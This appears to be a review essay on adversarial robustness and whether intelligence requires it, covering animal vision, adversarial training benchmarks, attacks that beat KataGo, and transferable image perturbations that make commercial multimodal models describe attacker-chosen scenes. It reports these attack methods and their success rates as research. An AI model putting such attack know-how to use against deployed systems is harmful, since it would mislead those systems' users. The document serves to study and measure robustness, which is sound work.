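Most of these show the opposite fault from adversarial examples, though people sometimes call them nature's adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation changes the response while the right answer stays the same. In Tinbergen's experiment, nearly everything about the parent had changed, including whether it could provide food, but the chicks kept pecking, a fault called excessive invariance. Because the chicks ignored most of what distinguishes a gull from a stick, the experiment suggests that they might be very hard to disturb with small changes, but this stability would not mean that they see correctly.

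The television static that a network confidently labelled "lion" is a closer match to the rod. In both cases, a response that works well on ordinary inputs is at least as strong for an input very unlike them.

Evolution is also unlikely to produce tiny perturbations. A pattern on a body has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and a living animal has to try out each variant. A change too faint for the receiver's eyes to detect reliably would not help the animal that has it. The deceptions found in nature are therefore large and visible, whether or not smaller ones would work in a laboratory.

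### Body patterns evolved against a network

Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, simulated this kind of evolution. Many animals settle conflicts by comparing body size, and the smaller one retreats, so an animal that looked bigger than it was could win without a fight.

The researchers pasted a model bird into 40,000 small images of natural scenes, varying its position, angle, brightness and height (from 20 to 40 pixels). They trained a network with four convolutional layers to estimate the bird's size. Then, for a small, a medium and a large bird, they calculated how each pixel of the body should change to increase the estimate. They averaged the result over 128 scenes so that the pattern would not depend on one background or angle. They then changed the bird slightly and repeated the calculation many times.

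The birds' edges became more pronounced, their centres grew darker, and they took on colours that were absent from the network's training data. All three birds looked considerably larger to the network. The patterns usually fooled four other separately trained networks, and the researchers also found patterns that worked at every viewing distance they tested.

Yet the large bird still looked larger than the medium one, and the medium one larger than the small one. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that this is because a larger body has more pixels that can be used to exaggerate its size. An animal that overestimated every rival would lose nothing if it still retreated from the right ones. Selection acts on the decision, not on the accuracy of the estimate behind it, so evolution may not have removed such weaknesses. However, the simulation compared birds that had been through the same number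 of steps, and the order could change if a small bird evolved a better pattern before its larger rivals did.

The simulation only loosely resembles evolution. The birds improved by following gradients, which no real population can compute, and the network that judged them did not evolve in response. The researchers also did not keep the changes small. Laan and de Polavieja mention Trinidadian guppies, which evolve brighter colours where there are few predators, and speculate that these colours may partly work as adversarial examples for the brains of potential mates, but nobody has tested this.

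### White-box attacks on a model fly

Researchers have mapped the connections in the fruit fly's visual system and built a network from the map. It has about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, and it receives light at 721 points. The map determines which neurons connect, and training on film clips sets only 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. Researchers can compute gradients through this network, so they can now run a white-box test on the model, though not on the fly itself.

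Garcia-Duran and colleagues also worked out why their optimised patterns made the model miss approaching objects. The changes were large. In one type of attack, the smallest patterns that reliably worked had an ℓ2 length of about 16 on a surface of 128 by 128 values, equivalent to changing every value by an eighth of the range from black to white.

Flies detect motion partly by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an approaching object, the relevant neighbours lie on a line outwards from the centre of the view. Let C be the brightness at a point minus the average brightness, and let τ be the delay. The signal for approach is the average of

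C(inner, earlier) · C(outer, later) − C(outer, earlier) · C(inner, later).

Suppose a bright spot with C = 1 moves from the inner point to the outer one, and C is otherwise 0. The signal is 1 × 1 − 0 = 1, which indicates expansion. If the spot turns dark on the way, the signal is 1 × (−1) − 0 = −1, which indicates contraction. This reversal is the reverse-phi illusion. The adversarial patterns reversed the same signal without flicker, through their arrangement of light and dark on the object's surface.

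The researchers then designed patterns that minimized this signal, without using the network. These patterns lowered the model's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3, while patterns that maximized the signal kept the probability above 0.8. An attacker therefore needs to know only a calculation that all flies seem to use, and doesn't need access to a fly's brain.

Experimenters could test whether this holds in live flies by showing a fly an approaching disc with one of these patterns and seeing whether it fails to jump away. Garcia-Duran and colleagues have already made a good control, a second set of patterns that are just as unlike the training patterns but that the model classifies correctly. If flies escaped from the control discs but not from the others, unfamiliarity would not explain the difference.

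If flies are robust to adversarial attacks, their detailed wiring doesn't seem to be the reason. Two similar networks without that wiring resisted every type of attack tested better than the model with it.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how large a change has to be to make ten trained versions of the model report the wrong direction of motion. The input was a film of moving stripes, and an optimised attack could change every point in every frame by up to ε. The attack needed an ε of 0.21 to 0.27 times the stripes' contrast. Stripes differ from the average brightness by half their contrast, so the change had to be roughly half as strong as the stripes. Random changes of the same size failed in all 660 attempts. Adding stripes that moved the other way also worked, but they had to be about twice as strong as the optimised change.

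By this measure the model is hard to fool, at least compared with networks that confuse a panda with a gibbon. But ordinary networks that Dhawan trained on the same task were not much easier to fool. The smallest was fooled by perturbations of about 0.13 of the contrast, and two larger ones by perturbations of 0.15 to 0.25. The task, judging the direction of stripes with 721 light sensors, may simply leave few ways for a small perturbation to cause an error.

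The model also doesn't reliably share a known weakness of live flies, which turn when shown a certain still gradient pattern. Dhawan showed 50 versions of the model a similar pattern in two mirror-image forms. Three versions responded as flies do to one form and three others did so to the mirror image, but none did so to both. The model may therefore lack other weaknesses that flies have, or have weaknesses that flies don't share.

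### Robustness without intelligence

Suppose that live flies and rats do turn out to resist small chosen changes. Several explanations would have nothing to do with intelligence.

One is that they have coarse eyes. In a detector that adds up d weighted inputs, chosen changes have about √d times the effect of random changes of the same size. If the detector can just tolerate random changes of size a, it can tolerate chosen changes up to about a/√d. This limit is higher for a coarse eye because it has fewer inputs. The table assumes that the detector tolerates random changes of a quarter of the range from black to white.

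| Input | Number of values | √d | Chosen change it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model's eye at one moment | 721 | 27 | 0.9% of the range |
| Object 40 degrees wide, at a rat's finest resolution | 6,400 | 80 | 0.3% |
| Fly model's eye over 0.3 seconds (15 frames) | 10,815 | 104 | 0.2% |
| Colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 0.06% |

The figure for rats assumes two sample points per degree, because the finest stripes they can resolve are half a degree wide. An attacker has less advantage against a small eye, but can regain some of it by changing every frame of a film, as the third row shows. Real brains don't just compute simple sums, but the calculation shows how an animal that evolved only to cope with noise could also become fairly resistant to attack. Noise in the animal's own receptors adds to the evolutionary pressure to cope with noise, because it is always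 present.

Eyes also smooth the image through gap junctions, electrical connections that let neighbouring cells in the retina share signals. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a fixed filter modelled on these connections in front of three standard image networks. Under a multi-step attack, the networks classified 44% to 68% of images correctly, compared with about 10% when the researchers used image compression as the defence. Adding random black and white specks to the training images raised accuracy to between 69% and 85%.

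The advantage disappeared when Yue and colleagues let gradients pass through the filter during training. The filter may therefore have protected the networks largely by hiding the gradient from the attacker. Hiding the gradient is a poor defence for a computer system because a better attack can get around it, but it may be enough for an animal, since no predator or rival can compute the gradient of its brain.

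Movement also makes an attacker's task harder. In Muratore and colleagues' studies, the rats' heads tilted up or down over a range of about 60 degrees between trials, so the same picture fell on different parts of the retina. A perturbation that has to line up with particular receptors would rarely line up with them twice. Movement protects less against a pattern on the object itself, which moves with the object and can be designed to work from many angles.

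Many experiments give an animal very few wrong answers to choose from. A rat that chooses between two feeding tubes has one boundary between its answers, while a network with 1,000 labels has many, including boundaries between dog breeds that most people can't tell apart. A small change to an image might alter what the rat sees without changing which tube it chooses.

If explanations like these are correct, robustness is easy to achieve, and a fly's robustness would be no more a sign of intelligence than that of a device that tells day from night. This kind of robustness would also be a poor foundation for later abilities, because our ancestors would have lost most of the protection of a coarse eye as their eyesight improved. A person's optic nerve has about a million fibres, for which √d is about 1,000. If people are robust, their robustness must have some other source. Monkey neurons do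 not obviously provide it, since Guo and colleagues found that they are about as easy to disturb as the neurons of robustly trained networks.

Intelligence could still require robustness. A mammal can't think without a heartbeat, even though having one is no sign of intelligence. But the argument from animals relies on simple creatures as evidence that robustness comes first and that everything else depends on it. If live flies fail the test with the approaching disc, they lack the robustness the argument assumes. If they pass because they have only a few hundred light sensors, we learn little about what a more capable mind would need.

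## Can a machine be highly capable and still fragile?

A broadly capable but fragile machine would refute the strict claim that intelligence requires robustness, however live flies turn out to behave. Researchers can now test that claim properly because machines can do far more than GoogLeNet, which could only label pictures.

### Two opposed intuitions

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out arguments on both sides. Some people argue that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any person, would by definition not be fooled by a tiny perturbation. On this view, robustness will come by itself as machines improve. Others argue that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because optical illusions fool intelligent people. They add that attackers improve along with defenders, and that a person who became more resistant to poison would not become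 noticeably more intelligent.

Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides "dubious" and endorse neither. They include them to show that people can find a plausible case for almost any view of this kind, and that only measurement can therefore decide. Both arguments do have gaps. The superintelligence argument makes robustness part of the definition, so no machine could be a counterexample. The illusion argument shows only that intelligent beings make some mistakes of perception, and most illusions are not ordinary pictures with a small, deliberately chosen change.

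### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

To replace such arguments with data, Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a range of tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the test scores on the same scale and found the weighted sum that varied most between models. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a robustness test, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. For image networks, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability.

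| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: text problems selected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: text altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: text altered by stronger methods | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that networks find hard | 97.9% |
| White-box attack on ImageNet photographs, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | −41.8% |

The first four tests use fixed inputs that nobody designed to fool the models now being tested, so a new model can do well just by being better at the task. AdvGLUE, for example, consists of altered questions from an older test called GLUE. Scores on the unaltered questions have a 61.7% correlation with capability, about as strong as that of AdvGLUE scores. Only the last test searches for new perturbations against each network, so only it measures adversarial robustness in the strict sense. On that test,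 more accurate networks tended to be less robust.

That correlation comes from 63 image networks, all of them adversarially trained, and it may say more about how people trained them than about capability. Stronger adversarial training usually makes a network more robust and less accurate. Here is an invented example with four networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, mild adversarial training | 70% | 20% |
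| Small, strong adversarial training | 58% | 30% |
| Large, mild adversarial training | 80% | 25% |
| Large, strong adversarial training | 68% | 35% |

When trained the same way, the large network does better than the small one in both columns, yet the rank correlation across all four networks is −60%. A negative correlation across a mixed collection of systems is therefore compatible with the claim that more capable systems tend to be more robust, other things being equal.

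### A superhuman player that loses to a weak one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. With as few as 64 search steps per move, it plays better than any person.

In 2023, Wang and others trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version that used 4,096 search steps per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a ring, and loses the whole ring.

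Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far better than people, an opponent has only a limited number of legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contain such rings. In each of the second defence's nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or reached its computing limit. The third defence came from a suspicion about KataGo's convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues thought it might miss the shape of a large ring because it processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so they trained a new program with a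 vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

Each time, they then trained new adversaries.

| Defence | Adversary's method | Search steps per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Two free stones | 512 | 91% |
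| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks the programs had trained on. After training on the practice positions, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But new adversaries found other versions of the ring, and one found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't retake because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The separately trained adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. The different rings look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to deal with. Tseng and colleagues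 also mention concurrent work on a network that combines both designs, which was more robust but still misjudged some ring positions.

Extra search cut the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, but the strongest ring attacks still won often against 65,536 steps of search.

These defeats test a broader kind of robustness than small changes to an input do. The adversary plays a whole game and reaches positions that differ from ordinary ones by many stones, so the test is whether a system can achieve a goal against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. The argument from agency relies on this kind of robustness. According to that argument, a capable learner will get rid of weaknesses that make it lose games. But KataGo learned by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Tseng and colleagues think this training method is a likely cause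 of the weakness, since changing the network's design didn't help.

KataGo is a counterexample to the idea that superhuman skill at a task brings robustness at that task. It is not a counterexample to the broader claim that intelligence requires robustness, because it is as narrow as Deep Blue. A defender of the argument from understanding may reply that KataGo never grasped what a surrounded group is, which beginners learn quickly. That seems fair, but it means a player can be far better than any person at ordinary Go without that concept.

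### More data and larger networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows the progress of adversarial training on images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks listed there with networks trained only for accuracy.

| Image collection and budget | Best robust accuracy | That network's accuracy on clean images | Best standard network on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
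| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may lack the best recent work. Robust accuracy is 30 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes.

The limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for CIFAR-10 comes from a formula. They fitted it to the results of networks of many sizes, trained on different amounts of computer-generated images:

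loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but E remains no matter how large N and D become. Better training images lower E, but the predicted limit already assumes perfect ones. Reaching that limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. On 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024, the calculation would take about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress depends on better training methods and network designs. The record has since risen about one point from their 74%.

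These networks became more robust with size because their training rewarded robustness. Whether size and data help without such training depends on the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. It measured how much accuracy each model lost when photographs were covered with geometric patterns, made noisy or blurry, or replaced with pictures in other artistic styles. On average, the loss was 3.2 percentage points smaller for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points smaller for every tenfold increase in model size. The larger models were usually trained on more data too, so the two effects overlap.

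Data quality also mattered. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on carefully selected pictures, lost 10.3% of its correct answers, slightly less than two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures. Even so, people coped better with the patterns than most of the models in a direct comparison. On an easy task with ten possible answers, six people stayed above 93% correct at every level of difficulty.

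Most of these changes are easy to see, and Zimmerli and colleagues did not use gradients to tailor them to each model. The results are therefore similar to the high correlation for ImageNet-A. More capable networks handle unusual images better, which is useful but different from adversarial robustness.

Feng, Linsley and colleagues did test optimised perturbations in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the answer. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet needed larger changes, which supports the graded claim. The −41.8% in *Safetywashing* does not necessarily contradict this, because Ren and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 and looked only at adversarially trained networks. A fixed budget can also hide progress. Suppose changes of 0.2/255 are enough to fool one network, while a better network withstands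 anything below 0.8/255. The better network tolerates four times as much, but both score zero at 8/255.

Feng and colleagues also checked where in the picture the perturbations fell. More accurate networks were harder to fool, but their perturbations targeted the parts that people rely on to recognise the object less, so in this respect the networks were less like us. Adversarial training improved both tolerance to perturbations and the match with people. *Harmonisation*, which trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, also improved both, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

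### Size and robustness in language models

Language models offer a wider range of capability. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models from two families, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. An attacker could add a short, optimised string to the end of a text without changing the correct answer. Howe and colleagues counted only texts a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not look like fragility.

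Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model of one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. The spam and word-length results are evidence against a graded claim, since capability rose while robustness fell or stayed flat. The film-review results are evidence for it, but all these models are small by the standards of 2026.

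Adversarial training helped at every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computing power to get there. Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. Let C be the computing power spent on adversarial training, and suppose that an attacker who wants to succeed 2% of the time has to spend an amount proportional to

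C^s.

If the exponent s is 1, the attacker has to double their spending whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. If s is 0.5, the attacker needs to spend only √2, or about 1.4, times as much. The exponent was below 1 for every model size tested, so attacks would succeed more often if both sides doubled their spending. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage.

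### Pictures that mislead general-purpose models

None of the classifiers is intelligent in the everyday sense. There is a much stronger case for calling the models behind today's chatbots intelligent, because they answer questions on most subjects, write programs and discuss pictures.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs to make such models describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They optimised each change on three freely available image networks and relied on it to work on the commercial models too. They had no access to the commercial models' internals and did not query them while designing the changes. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged the description of the altered photograph close enough to a description of the chosen scene. In a separate test, they asked the models questions about altered photographs.

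| Model | Success of an attack from 2025, budget 16/255 | Success of the new attack, 8/255 | Success of the new attack, 16/255 | Accuracy on questions, before and after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 52% | 77.2% | 69.6%, then 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4% | 40% | 81.6% | 45.2%, then 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7% | 53% | 80.9% | 67.6%, then 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.7% | 59% | 83.2% | 78.8%, then 20.5% |
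| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 25% | 79.7% | 57.5%, then 10.3% |

All five models would have seemed robust if tested only with the 2025 attack. Even the new figures probably understate how fragile the models are, since a white-box attack on them should do at least as well.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports similar attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the best case, 97% of attacks succeeded when the attackers could ask the model some questions first, and 93% when they could not. The attacks kept the typical change to a pixel value below about 3% of its range.

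These changes are larger than the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The limit of 16/255 is four times the usual one for large photographs, and a careful viewer may notice the changes. But people made few mistakes with changes of this size in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, which used a different attack.

The attack that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested on people allows a rough comparison with models at a smaller size. Nie and colleagues' changes at 8/255 have a root-mean-square size of about 2.5% of the range, which is an ℓ2 length of nearly 10 for a 224 by 224 image. At about that length, people chose the attacker's category roughly 10% of the time, while the six commercial models tested at 8/255 described the attacker's scene 48% of the time on average. Both teams designed their images using other networks, not the people or models they tested. But people chose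 from nine labels and the models described the images freely, so the comparison shows only that the models are considerably easier to mislead, not exactly how much easier.

### Does more thinking help?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much they reason. Earlier work by Zaremba and others, cited by Howe and colleagues, suggests that more reasoning time can reliably make language models more robust. Nie and colleagues found no such protection for images when they tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% at high effort. In one case, the model resisted the attack when it answered immediately but described the attacker's scene after reasoning at length.

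The rise of six points may be chance. Still, there was no clear benefit, whereas in Go more search reduced some adversaries' wins to almost nothing. A likely reason is that search gives a Go program new evidence. The program plays out the next moves and, if it looks far enough ahead, reaches the position in which the ring is lost. A model that reasons about a picture usually has only the information its image-processing part has already extracted. If that information is misleading, further reasoning can add detail to a mistaken description of the scene. A model that could crop the picture, blur it or look at it again might do better, much as an animal gains some protection by moving its head.

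### What a defender of necessity can say

If GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.6 is intelligent in the everyday sense, then adversarial robustness is not strictly necessary for intelligence, at least at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Someone who believes it is necessary could dispute this counterexample in several ways.

One reply is that the model's perception is fragile but its reasoning is not, just as a mathematician with poor sight can still do mathematics. This is reasonable, and the strongest results in mathematics do not depend on pictures. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. But accepting this reply means giving up the argument from animals, because if a system can reason well while its perception is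 easy to disturb, stable perception is not a necessary foundation for intelligence.

A defender of the claim that intelligence requires robustness could also deny that these models are intelligent. That denial is harder to defend for systems that settle questions specialists had worked on for decades than it was for GoogLeNet. If it is based only on the models' fragility, it makes the claim true by definition.

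The defender's best remaining point is that the two kinds of evidence come from different systems. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, not the models that produced the proof, so the most capable systems may be more robust. The results so far suggest at most a gradual improvement. Across the 24 models that Nie and colleagues attacked at 16/255, the average success rate was 77.1% for the ten they class as frontier models and 81.7% for the other fourteen. Even this small gap may have another cause, since an attack designed on freely available networks works best on models that process images similarly. To find out whether robustness rises with capability, researchers would have to attack successive versions of the same model, with new perturbations for each and the same effort every time.
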